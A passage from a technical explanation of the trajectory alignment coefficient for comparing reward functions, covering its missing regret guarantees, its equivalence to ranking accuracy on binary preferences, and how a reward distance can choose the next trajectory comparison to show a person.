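Muslimani and colleagues prove no bound on regret, and none can hold without conditions on which trajectories the person sees. For example, someone whose true reward is R_A might compare two runs from state 1, one that moves to state 2 and stays there and one that keeps switching between the states. Neither run ever stays in state 1, so the faulty reward R_E from earlier gives each run the same return as R_A does. R_E therefore gets a coefficient of 1, even though an agent that optimizes it ends up with the worst policy. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories with clearly different behavior, for instance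 from agents partly trained on different rewards.

The coefficient also ignores how much each disagreement matters. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the formula to sets of binary preferences between trajectories. If there are no ties and the reward ranks a fraction a of the pairs correctly, the coefficient is 2a − 1, so it is equivalent to the ranking accuracy that developers use for reward models. Shang and colleagues found that this accuracy poorly predicted the true reward gained in training.

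A distance can still help decide what to ask the person next. R_A and R_E both score 1 on the two runs above, but the distance of 0.89 between them shows that at least one is badly wrong. They differ only on staying in state 1, so one more comparison that includes a run staying there would show which is wrong.
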